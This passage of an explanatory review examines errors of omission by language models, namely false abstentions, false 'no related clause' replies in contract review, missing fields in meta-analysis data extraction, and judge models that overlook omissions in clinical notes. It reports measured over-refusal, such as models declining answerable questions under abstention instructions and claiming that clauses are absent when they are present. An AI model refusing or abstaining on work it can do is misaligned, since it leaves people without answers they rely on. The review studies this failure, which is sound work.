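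*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) also reports results separately for the two kinds of context, in a test of legal question answering. The four models tested correctly refused 81.9% of the time when the context wasn't enough to answer the question. When it was enough, they gave a fully supported, correct and complete answer 61.0% of the time. The remaining 39% were not all refusals, because incomplete or unsupported answers also counted as failures.

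### Enough text, but false

A sufficiency check cannot catch a passage that clearly states something untrue, because the definition of sufficiency requires only a plausible answer. The small models in Setiawan's August 2026 study often answered from altered passages even when told to abstain if the context lacked information.

His "false abstention cost" is the share of questions that the model answered correctly under that instruction with five supporting passages, but refused when it had fewer, even though they were still answerable. When two of the five passages were irrelevant, the instruction raised this share from 2.2% to 8.7%. The measure probably understates the harm, because it leaves out questions that the instruction stopped the model from answering even with all five supporting passages.

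Setiawan then added a check against the model's memory. The model answered once with the passages and once without, and the system abstained if the two answers disagreed and the model was fairly confident in the one from memory. This cut the share of altered questions that the system answered from 41.6% to 13.3%. But even when all five passages supported the right answer, the system now refused 49.8% of the questions the model had shown it could answer. A less strict version used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer. It answered 14.0% of the altered questions and refused 31.0% of the answerable ones.

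Both checks depend on the model remembering something relevant. On HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the questions from memory, so the checks had almost nothing to compare. A private lease would pose the same problem, since the model has never seen it.

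## Contract review and the false "no related clause"

Lawyers who review contracts have to establish which clauses are missing as well as which are present. Before one company buys another, for instance, the buyer's lawyers check whether any of the seller's customers have the right to cancel their contracts after a change of ownership. If the lawyers report that no contract has such a clause, the buyer will rely on that answer.

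*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used test of contract review. It has 510 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator, and it covers 41 clause types, from governing law to caps on liability. Law students with 70–100 hours of training marked the passages that belong to each type, and three more annotators checked every mark. For each type, a system either returns the clause from the contract or reports that there is none. The marked text for one type averages about 0.25% of a contract. In the 102 test contracts, 1,244 of the 4,182 questions have a marked clause and 2,938 have none.

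### What a missed clause costs

Hendrycks and colleagues consider recall (the share of relevant passages that a system returns) more important here than precision (the share of returned passages that are relevant). A lawyer can dismiss an irrelevant clause by reading it. At 30% precision, that means reading about two irrelevant clauses for each relevant one, which is still much quicker than reading the whole contract. A false "no related clause" is much harder to catch. If the missed clause lets a major customer cancel, the buyer may learn of it only after paying for the company.

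A surplus clause can do more harm if someone relies on it without checking. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) gives the example of an invented cap on liability, which a client might treat as the limit of its risk for months. Surplus clauses also do more harm when there are so many that reviewers run out of time or stop trusting the tool. The balance depends on how rare the clause is. *The More the Better?* (2026) calculates, for errors in financial memos, that the rarer a problem is, the more expensive each miss must be to justify extra false alarms.

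### False absence claims in ContractEval

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2025) tested 19 models on CUAD's test contracts and counted false "no related clause" replies separately from other errors. The prompt cast the model as an assistant to senior lawyers and asked for the exact sentences that address the question, or the reply "No related clause" if no part of the text was relevant. Each model received the full contract, so a failed search could not cause a miss, and a false "no related clause" is a false claim that the contract contains nothing relevant.

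The paper describes the rate as a share of "test cases", which must mean the questions that have a marked clause. Only about 30% of all the questions have one, so if the rate covered every question, the highest rate of 30.6% would mean that a model missed essentially all the marked clauses. The figure is therefore a missing-answer rate.

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the lowest rate, at 0%. Liu and colleagues call this "an impressive result" and take it to mean that the model found relevant content every time. A model that always returns some text would also score 0%, so this result needs checking against Gemma's other scores.

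The paper does not list precision P and recall R, but it gives two standard combinations of them, F1 and F2, from which both can be recovered:

1/P + 1/R = 2/F1

1/P + 4/R = 5/F2

Gemma's F1 of 0.188 and F2 of 0.246 imply recall of about 31% and precision of about 13.5%. Recall here is the share of marked clauses that the model returned in full, and a false positive is any text returned for a question with no marked clause. Gemma must have returned text for about 84% of the questions with no marked clause. It seldom said that a clause was absent, whether or not the contract contained one.

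The next table applies the same calculation to other models. The first column of figures comes from the paper. The other two are approximate and assume that the paper pooled all the questions.

| Model | False "no related clause" (%) | Marked clause returned in full (%) | Text returned when no clause was marked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | 31 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 71 | 48 |
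| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5 | 62 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 69 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2 | 70 | 20 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 11.0 | 49 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8 | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 30.6 | 35 | 6 |

The last row shows a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The last two rows show results without the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

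Gemma's zero might also be a result of how the replies were scored. If the scoring software looked for the exact phrase "No related clause", it would count any refusal worded differently as returned text rather than as a missed clause. Reading a few dozen of Gemma's replies would show whether this happened.

The false "no related clause" rate counts only some of the failures in the table. GPT-4.1 failed to return about 31% of the marked clauses in full. It claimed that there was no clause for 7% of all marked clauses, and returned something incomplete or wrong for the other 24%. Some of these incomplete or wrong replies will be silent omissions, such as a termination clause without its notice period. Others may lack only a few words that the annotators happened to include.

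### Laziness or low confidence

Liu and colleagues suggest that open models wrongly reply "no related clause" more often because of "laziness" in thinking or low confidence, but they did not measure either.

The table fits low confidence better, at least in the sense that Qwen needs more support before it returns anything. Its high miss rate comes with the lowest rate of surplus text. Subtracting both error rates from 100, as with the NoMIRACL results, gives a gap of about 69 points for Qwen3 8B and 73 for GPT-4.1. By this measure, Qwen was nearly as good as GPT-4.1 at telling whether a clause existed, but more likely to say that none did. The measure slightly overstates every model's performance, because it counts text from the wrong clause as a find. Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, was further behind GPT-4.1. It missed 21.4% of clauses and still returned text for about 20% of the questions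 without one.

The thinking mode offers a rough test of laziness as an explanation, since it makes the model do more work. It lowered the false "no related clause" rate for all five Qwen versions that Liu and colleagues tried. For the compressed AWQ version, the rate fell from 30.6% to 12.5%. But the share of clauses that this version returned in full also fell, from about 35% to 13%, so the extra reasoning did not make it better at extracting them. Compression alone raised the false "no related clause" rate from 24.8% to 30.6%, which laziness doesn't easily explain, because compression works by rounding the model's numbers.

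### A system that returned too much

A system can also be set up to avoid misses even if it often returns text when there is no relevant clause. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, examined an older model, a version of RoBERTa trained on CUAD to highlight passages rather than write replies. It returned text for 1,335 (45.4%) of the 2,938 test questions with no marked clause.

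This model scores each candidate passage by how strongly it favors that passage over giving no answer. The user sees only passages whose scores reach a cutoff. Tekin used 62 other contracts to set a separate cutoff for each clause type. He started at the highest score and lowered the cutoff until it recovered 90% of the marked passages, with no limit on surplus text.

The rule reached its target for 28 clause types. For another 12, no cutoff recovered 90% of the passages, so Tekin kept the lowest one available, which lets nearly everything through. As a result, the system returned text for all 95 test contracts that had no clause against disparaging the other party, and for all 70 that had no minimum purchase commitment.

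For eleven clause types, the system returned text for between 98.6% and 100% of the questions without a clause. These types account for 942 of the 1,335 errors. For the remaining types the rate was about 20%, so the overall rate of 45.4% is mostly due to a few very low cutoffs.

The remaining clause type, source code escrow, had no examples in the 62 contracts. Without a cutoff, the system returned nothing for it on any test contract. It therefore scored a perfect 0% for surplus text but missed all five marked passages in the one test contract that had the clause.

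The system recovered 82.2% of the marked passages by returning a lot of extra text. It returned 30,464 pieces, about 300 per contract, and only a fifth of them matched a marked passage. Many were overlapping versions of the same sentence, which better software could merge. Even so, a lawyer might reasonably prefer reading the contract to reading 300 excerpts.

This kind of model can just as easily fail in the opposite way. Hendrycks and colleagues cut long contracts into overlapping windows, more than 99% of which contained no relevant clause. They report that models trained normally on such data learn to return nothing every time, because that is usually correct. The researchers had to give the empty windows less weight in training.

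Some of the surplus text may be correct. No lawyer reviewed the errors Tekin reported, and a question counts as having no clause if the annotators marked none. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests, left CUAD out partly because of concerns that its annotations needed another look. For example, *LexGLUE* reports that annotators sometimes marked the parties to a contract by name alone and sometimes marked a longer passage. Such inconsistencies affect every study based on CUAD, including ContractEval.

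### Errors by clause type

Yadav and Gurugubelli ran four models three times over all 510 CUAD contracts. Their prompt asked for all 41 clause types at once and required each to be either quoted or marked as not present. It also told the models to include exceptions and conditions, and to scan the contract again before finishing. The last column is again 100 minus the two error rates:

| Model | Clauses missed (%) | Absent clauses "found" (%) | Gap (points) |
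|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 19.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8 | 13.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0 | 7.7 | 74.3 |

The four models were almost equally good at telling whether a clause was there, but they differed in which error they made. A buyer worried about missed clauses would choose Gemini, while one short of reviewers might choose Llama.

Llama had the highest overall accuracy of the four models, 89.0%, because most clause types are absent from most contracts and it was good at reporting their absence. But it missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses, which include liability caps, minimum purchases and agreed damages, and returned the right content for only 12.1% of them.

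When the models did find a clause, their output was often faulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, rejected 65–74% of the outputs for numeric clauses and clauses about rights and obligations, compared with 29–35% for dates and durations. A single missing exception was enough for rejection, and nobody compared the judge's decisions with a lawyer's.

In 23.7% of Qwen's rejected answers, the judge flagged a missing condition, which is a silent omission. Yadav and Gurugubelli give the example of a non-compete clause that loses the words "within 50 miles". GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions instead, and the judge flagged this in 21.0% of its rejected answers. Yadav and Gurugubelli describe these additions as invention, but that may be unfair. The judge saw only the text the annotators had marked, not the full contract, so it could not tell an invented condition from a real one they had left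 unmarked.

### A debate that removes surplus clauses

The same study tested a remedy on another open model, Gemma 4 26B, using 120 of the contracts. After a first extraction, copies of the model reviewed the results in different roles. A skeptic challenged each result with questions suited to the clause type, such as whether an amount appeared in the contract. A supporter defended it using only exact quotes, a verifier searched the contract independently, and a judge decided.

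The debate cut the number of clauses wrongly reported as present from 524 to 287, or by 45%. The share of clauses missed fell only from 15.8% to 14.4%, or by about 20 clauses. The rules of the debate probably explain part of why misses fell so much less. A clause that the first pass had marked as absent could be added only if the verifier confirmed it and the debaters agreed. Yadav and Gurugubelli chose this rule because inventing clauses had been the more common error in their first experiment. A firm more worried about misses could relax the rule, but Yadav and Gurugubelli did not test that.

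Unlike most of the prompt changes tried on NoMIRACL, the debate reduced both errors, and the gap rose from 68.8 to 77.2 points. GPT-5.2 scored 77.3 on the same contracts in a single pass. The debate result comes from one run with one model. It also wasn't compared with a simpler second check, so we don't know how much the specialized questions contributed.

### Newer models

Results from later in 2026 show fewer misses, but on different tests. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had models extract 26 items from each of 24 contracts. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 90.2% and a precision of 68.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 86.2% and 77.7%. GPT-5.4 didn't necessarily report the other 9.8% as absent, because the score also counts wrong extractions as misses. The researchers picked contracts that seemed to contain at least 22 of the 26 items, so the models had few chances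 to extract something that wasn't there. The researchers work for the company that makes Olava Extract, the model that came first.

Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, tested models on ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs each contract with 17 statements. The model must decide whether the contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention the matter. Gemma 4 26B wrongly answered "NotMentioned" for 51 of the 1,188 statements (4.3%) that the contracts supported or contradicted. Of the 903 statements that the contracts didn't mention, it wrongly judged 238 (26.4%) to be supported or contradicted. Even much smaller open models, such as Ministral 3 3B and Qwen3.5 4B, gave a false "NotMentioned" less than 10% of the time, so open models don't have a general reluctance to answer. Judging a given statement may be easier than finding and copying out a clause.

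The strongest models have made little further progress on that dataset. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 81.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 82.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A much smaller 2021 model trained on the dataset's own labels reached 86.9% in Baratov and colleagues' rerun. Some of the large models' apparent errors may be disagreements with the annotators about when a contract "mentions" something.

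Asking again doesn't help much either. When Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over three replies, accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most, and in some cases it fell. For many of the errors, the model gave the same wrong label every time, so a lawyer who repeats a question and gets the same "not mentioned" has learned little about whether that answer is true.

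## Data marked "not specified" in research papers that report it

Researchers who combine the results of scientific studies fill in forms much as contract reviewers do. A systematic review collects the studies on a question. In data extraction, a reviewer or a model then records each paper's methods, participants and results in a form. A meta-analysis pools the studies' numbers into one estimate. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the numbers a meta-analysis needs. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, these are the number of events and the number of people in each group. For a measured outcome such as blood pressure, these are each group's mean, standard deviation and size.

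*Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024) evaluated whether models could extract trial results well enough for fully automatic meta-analysis, and found them promising but not yet reliable. Later studies show that most of the failures are missing numbers rather than wrong ones.

### One field in a pooled result

Take three invented trials of a blood pressure drug. A simple meta-analysis averages their effects, giving more weight to the more precise trials:

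pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the effect in trial i and SEᵢ is its standard error, a measure of uncertainty.

| Trial | Fall in blood pressure (mmHg) | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct pooled fall is 2.3 mmHg. If the model leaves the effect for trial C blank or writes "not specified", the software drops the trial and the pooled fall rises to 5.0. If the model copies a fall of 3 from an earlier time point in the same paper, the result is 3.7, which is closer to the correct figure. But if it misreads trial C's fall of 1.0 as 10, the result is 8.3.

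A blank and a false "not specified" have the same effect on the average, but a person may respond to them differently. A careful reviewer will take a blank for unfinished work and open the paper, but may take "not specified" for a finding about trial C and write that the trial did not report its result. A wrong number counts fully in the average, but anyone who compares it with the paper can catch it.

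Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, measured the effect on a real analysis. They had six open models extract data from 90 papers on intercropping (growing two crops together), then repeated a published analysis of whether intercropping uses land more efficiently when the two growing seasons overlap less. The repeated analysis excluded any record that lacked the necessary yields or dates.

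With the human-extracted data from those 90 papers, the slope of the relationship was 0.290, compared with about 0.211 in the original analysis of 100 papers. The other ten were left out because the researchers could not reliably match their files to the data. Losing them apparently raised the estimate by more than a third even though none of the numbers were wrong, although 0.211 is still within the new confidence interval.

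With the simplest prompting method, the data from each of the six models gave a positive slope, but most were too steep. Qwen3.6-27B's slope was the closest, at 0.295, but the model had returned no table for 42 of the 90 papers. The slope's confidence interval included zero, so a researcher relying on this data could not have concluded that the relationship existed. Some failures in the study were software errors rather than reading errors, and the analysis doesn't separate the effect of missing records from that of wrong ones.

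### Missing fields in 58 trials

*What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on 58 randomized trials from six meta-analyses about hypertension, diabetes and orthopedics. The researchers extracted the reference data from the trial papers rather than copying it from the published meta-analyses.

Of about 22,200 errors, 87.8% were missing fields and 10.3% were wrong values, such as a control group of 32 people instead of 17. Descriptions that left out a detail, such as "randomized" for a computer-generated 1:1 list, are also silent omissions, but they made up only 1.2% of the errors.

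Recall and precision here refer to individual values in the form, and the ranges cover different models and prompts:

| Type of field | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Study information, such as authors and participants | 52–84 | 78–98 |
| Study quality, such as blinding | 70–78 | Often above 95 |
| Statistical results | 21–76 | 81–92 with topic-specific prompts |

The statistical results matter most to the pooled estimate, and they had by far the lowest recall. Tan and D'Souza (2026) offer a likely reason in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*. The two models they tested did moderately well on single facts, such as a study's country or sample size, but performance fell sharply when the models had to link variables, statistical methods and effect sizes. The models almost never extracted a complete record correctly. One common failure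 was compressing several results from a dense passage into fewer records.

Li and colleagues tried three changes to their basic prompt. The figures are average changes in percentage points:

| Change | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-specific prompt | +14.8 | −0.8 |
| Combining the three models' outputs | +5.9 | +2.0 |
| Asking the model to review its own output | +1.8 | +0.1 |

The topic-specific prompts named the outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip and lower spine. The basic prompt was only a general request for relevant characteristics and outcomes, while the reference data contained just the measurements that each meta-analysis had used. Some of the "missing" fields may therefore have been details that the researchers wanted but hadn't named in the prompt, in which case the 87.8% figure partly reflects vague requests. Anyone designing a form could reduce this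 problem with little effort by naming the fields.

Combining the three models' outputs gave recall 14.3 points higher than GPT-4o-mini alone, 3.8 points higher than Gemini and 0.3 points lower than Grok. The merging rules favored a value that two models agreed on. The paper doesn't explain what happened when two models left a field empty and the third filled it in. If two blanks counted as agreement, merging would have discarded some correct values.

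Self-review helped least, even though the model received the paper again along with its first answers. Perhaps a model reviewing its answers mostly checks the values it wrote down, since a blank contains no value to check.

Some of the gaps may exist because the data was missing from the text the models received. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some data appeared only in charts. They also report that every paper fit within 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Full trial reports are often longer, so unless the token count is a mistake, part of the text may have been lost in conversion.

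### How 90% agreement hides false "not specified" entries

In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) built a custom version of ChatGPT and tested it on ten studies from each of two reviews, one about methods for tracking substance use and one about wellbeing programs. It agreed with the human reviewers on 91.45% of the fields in the first review and 89.31% in the second. Its most common error was to write "not specified" when the paper contained the information.

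An overall agreement rate doesn't show how often this error occurs, because it counts a false "not specified" the same as a wrong number. It also gives a trial's country as much weight as its main result. In the second review, agreement was 90.83% on study characteristics but only 77.50% on statistical results.

Fields that a paper really lacks can raise a model's agreement rate. Suppose a form has 100 fields and the paper lacks 30 of them. A model correctly writes "not specified" for those 30, but also writes it for ten fields that the paper does report, and gets everything else right. Its agreement rate is 90%, but its missing-answer rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%. If all ten false entries are among the form's 20 result fields, the model has wrongly marked half of the result fields "not specified".

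Some of the apparent errors may be defensible. Sercombe and colleagues found many false "not specified" entries where p-values were reported instead of the required measures of effect. A p-value indicates how surprising a result would be if the treatment did nothing, but not how large the effect was. If the paper gave only a p-value, "not specified" would be true of the effect size, but it would omit a result the reviewer could use.

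The human reviewers made mistakes too. In the first review, ChatGPT was right and the person wrong in 14 fields, or 3.25% of the total. That implies about 430 fields and 37 disagreements, so the person was wrong in more than a third of the disagreements. In the second review, the person was wrong in about four in 37 disagreements.

With the tool, each study took 27 seconds of model time and 13 minutes of human review, compared with 36 minutes for a person alone. Sercombe and colleagues did not measure how many false "not specified" entries the review would catch. Checking such an entry can mean searching the whole paper, so these are the entries a hurried reviewer is most likely to accept.

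### Gaps, partial answers and wrong values

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on data extraction from 36 sepsis studies used for a Japanese treatment guideline. It counted missing, incorrect and fabricated data separately. The tests took place in mid-2024, so the results describe an older generation of models. Averaged over three sessions, Claude 3 Sonnet filled in 80.7% of the outcome fields without error, ChatGPT-4o 64.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 27.8%. All three did better on background information, at 81.6% to 92.4%.

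The next table shows the errors among the 208 outcome fields in the first session. In each cell, the first number comes from the original prompt and the second from a version that also told the model to find and fix problems in its answer.

| Model | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 62 / 77 | 11 / 10 | 2 / 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 / 41 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 / 73 | 5 / 5 | 1 / 0 |

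Gemini failed to extract about two-thirds of the outcome fields with the original prompt, and self-review recovered nearly half of those. ChatGPT and Claude had more missing fields after self-review. This is weak evidence that self-review does harm, because it comes from a single session and the models often changed their answers between sessions. The share of outcome entries that stayed consistent was 44.8% for ChatGPT, 56.9% for Gemini and 65.6% for Claude. Reviewers may be able to use this inconsistency to decide what to check, by looking for values that appear in one run but not in another.

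The scores for background information do not reflect some silent omissions. Oami and colleagues counted an entry as free of error if it contained roughly 80% or more of the reference information, so an entry that listed four of a trial's five eligibility criteria could count as error-free.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard to newer models. They gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients, with 48 fields to fill in for each study. They marked an answer only partially correct if it gave a mean without the range, a count without the percentage, or all but one of the graft types.

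| Model | Fully correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 328 (85.4%) | 31 (8.1%) | 25 (6.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 326 (84.9%) | 37 (9.6%) | 21 (5.5%) |

These totals are sums of the paper's counts for pairs of answers. Partial answers made up 55% of GPT-5.2's faults and 64% of Gemini's, less than the "vast majority" that Vivekanantha and colleagues describe.

They argue that such gaps do little harm, because a reviewer who has the mean can find it in the paper and read off the range beside it. That is reasonable for a missing range, but less so when the model takes its list of procedures from a table and misses one that a few patients received and that the paper mentions only in the text. The reviewer would see nothing in the list to suggest that an item was missing. A missing standard deviation can also keep a trial out of the pooled estimate.

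The study mainly proposes running both models and having a person examine the fields where they differ. Vivekanantha and colleagues report that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but their own counts add up to 339 (88.3%). The method can also miss omissions. By the study's figures, the models gave the same response in 342 fields, of which 315 were fully correct. In the other 27, both models gave the same incomplete answer, so comparing them would not have flagged the omission.

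### Blank fields and claims of absence

None of these studies reports separate counts for blank fields and explicit claims of absence. Their definitions suggest that they would treat a false "not specified" as follows:

| Study | How a false "not specified" counts |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Missing, together with blanks |
| Sercombe and colleagues | A disagreement, described as the most common error but not counted separately |
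| Oami and colleagues | Missing, together with blanks |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Incorrect, together with wrong numbers |

The intercropping study counted a field as complete if it contained anything. An entry of "not reported" would therefore have counted as a complete field with a poor match, unless the software converted it to a blank.

The prompt can lead a model to record both cases the same way. Tan and D'Souza told their models to enter "null" if a paper's sample size was unavailable, so a null could mean that the paper gives no sample size or that the model didn't find it. The prompt could instead require the model to choose between "the paper states that this was not measured", "not found in the text I received" and "unclear". MetaRigor, built by Xie and colleagues, similarly keeps partial results and ambiguity instead of forcing an answer when a paper has conflicting or insufficient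 information. It also links each number it uses to a place in the source. When Xie and colleagues traced the archived outputs of three systems, they found that an omitted or mismatched result could change the statistics and carry through to the final report.

### Missing content in free-text answers

Omissions are harder to notice in a paragraph than in a form, where empty fields are visible. The reader has to know what should have been there, so Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked scientists to judge answers about their own papers. They developed a scheme of 20 error patterns from 68 answers, then tested it with ten more scientists.

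The scheme separates incorrect answers from incomplete ones, since an answer can be either, both or neither. An incomplete answer may ignore a whole section or one of several papers, miss the main point, or leave out details. In one case, a scientist asked about the main limitations of a modeling approach. The system discussed how much computation the approach needs but left out the paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially.

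The ten scientists first commented freely and then worked through a checklist based on the scheme. In their free comments, eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point, but only four noticed an ignored section and one an ignored paper. With the checklist, the number who spotted fabricated citation details rose from one to eight. The checklist turned up few further omissions, with one scientist reporting an ignored section and two an ignored paper. They may already have reported most of the omissions they could see. It is also easier to check a citation in an answer than to remember a section the answer left out. These numbers don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many omissions the answers contained.

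The scheme classifies false claims of absence as "retrieval failures", which it defines as cases where the search did not supply the needed text. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes had the relevant text and did not recognize it as the answer. The label therefore covers two faults, and better search would fix only one. The system used Mixtral-8x7B, a small model from 2023, so the errors are more useful for showing what can go wrong than how often it does.

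### Omissions measured against an expert's answer

Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, counted omissions in the answers of stronger models. They used 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes mammary tumors in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts answered questions about each paper, and the researchers combined their answers into one reference. They then looked for differences between that reference and each model's answers to 75 free-text questions:

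| Model | Answers with omissions | Answers with fabrications or distortions | Answers with points from the paper that the experts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |

By this count, 85% to 91% of the models' answers left something out. But in 68% to 83% of cases, the experts' combined answers also left out something that the model had found in the paper. If every difference is an error, the experts did almost as badly as the models.

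A model that leaves out a point an expert included has not always made an error. One question, about the most important methodological factors in a paper, had no fixed list of right answers. The experts chose different points, and some of what they wrote was irrelevant. The reference also combined the experts' answers, which set a standard that no single expert had to meet. In a separate comparison, the models' answers overlapped with individual experts' answers about as much as the experts' answers overlapped with each other.

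Some of the omissions mattered. The models often failed to comment on whether a study's sample was large enough, which affects how much readers should trust the study. In two cases, all three experts agreed that a paper helped meet a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer, but GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano did not, although the stricter reading was defensible. Counting these cases the same as differences in emphasis is a poor way to measure the quality of the answers.

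The same study contains a clearer test of overlooked content. The form included a question about whether each paper contradicted itself, and a human evaluator had found 13 contradictions. Given the full papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 detected only one, and GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected none. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results in the second test because of technical limits.

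Kokkas and colleagues conclude that the models had the ability but struggled with the length of the papers. Length is a plausible cause, but the shorter excerpts also indicated where to look. A fairer comparison would include excerpts of the same length without contradictions, to show whether the models were detecting contradictions or reporting one in every excerpt.

In the full papers, GPT-5 found five contradictions that the human evaluator had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three, though each model also reported at least one that did not exist.

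Human reviewers make enough extraction errors that a model's errors can be judged fairly only by comparison with theirs. Sercombe and colleagues cite a study of 87 reviewers whose error rates ranged from 28.3% to 31.2%, with little difference between novices and experienced reviewers. Those rates are higher than the roughly 10% disagreement in Sercombe and colleagues' own test, but the two studies used different papers and forms. Like the models, the human reviewers made more errors with statistical results than with study characteristics. Oami and colleagues also found mistakes in their human reference data and had to correct them.

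Sercombe and colleagues suggest using their tool as a second extractor alongside a person. If the person enters a number and the model writes "not specified", someone will see the conflict and check the paper. If both miss the number, nobody has a reason to check. These studies don't report how many human errors were omissions, so it is unknown how often that would happen.

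## Why automated judges miss facts left out of clinical notes

Experts found the silent omissions in answers about research papers by comparing each answer with what they knew of the paper. Expert review is too slow for a system that answers thousands of questions a day, so developers often use a judge model instead. If the judge overlooks omissions, the system will seem to make very few.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well judges detect omissions in clinical notes. They studied AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. A scribe's task resembles answering a question about a document, with the transcript as the document and the note as the answer. They cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of scribes' errors.

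The best of the eight basic judge designs tested flagged 8.3% of the notes that had a fact removed and 6.5% of the complete notes. A clinic that used this judge to estimate its scribe's omission rate would get about 6.5% if none of its notes had an omission and about 8.3% if all of them did.

Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two remedies they propose. They have released the benchmark, prompts and judgments, so others can check most of the results.

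### Building notes with a known omission

To test whether a judge catches omissions, researchers have to know what each note lacks. The clinician-written notes in two public collections may not be reliable references for this. PriMock57 pairs notes with consultations between British clinicians and actors, and ACI-Bench pairs them with simulated American visits. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts. In every note, it found at least one discrepancy that could affect how a reader understood or treated the patient, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

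Missing facts were the most common problem. If a note with a missing fact is used as the answer key, a scribe that leaves out the same fact loses no marks. Some notes also turned a guess into a certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The counts may be too high, since a single model did the audit under strict rules and PriMock57's notes are brief by design. But even a fraction of that many errors would make an answer key unreliable.

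The researchers therefore built their own key from the transcripts. The main steps were:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other model calls checked the list for unsupported or trivial items.
2. A model corrected the clinician's note until it agreed with the list. This became the complete version.
3. A model found every place where the note stated a given fact.
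4. The researchers removed that fact to make the flawed version. For the comparison group, they added or altered a fact instead.
5. Models from two different families checked the removals, and the researchers discarded pairs that failed.

The first step seems reliable. The researchers wrote 27 consultations and listed the facts in each, and the model recovered 646 of those 650 facts. The model's lists were much longer than the researchers' lists, so a later step kept only the facts whose absence would make a clinician consider the note deficient. This standard is still stricter than ordinary practice, because a good short note can leave out some of what a patient said.

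Removing a fact completely was difficult. About a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace passed the checks, so the benchmark also includes partial removals.

The dataset has 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, one note has a fact removed, and in the other 202, one note has a fact added or altered. The researchers excluded five of the omission pairs from the tests because they came from consultations used to tune a prompt, which left 293. The removed fact was absent from the edited note in 150 of these pairs, partly present in 86, and fully restated elsewhere in the note in 57. Two models also graded each fact's importance using a written guide that classes a drug allergy, for example, as critical.

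### Results for eight designs

The eight designs are the combinations of three two-way choices. The judge either checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also checks whether anything important is missing. It gives either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judges each note either once, or eight times with the results combined.

The main measure compares a judge's verdicts on the two notes in a pair:

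discrimination = share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The last two columns show how often the judge flagged a note when it saw only that note, as it would in practice.

| Judge checks | Reply | Times asked | Discrimination, added or altered facts | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged (%) | Complete notes flagged (%) |
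|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
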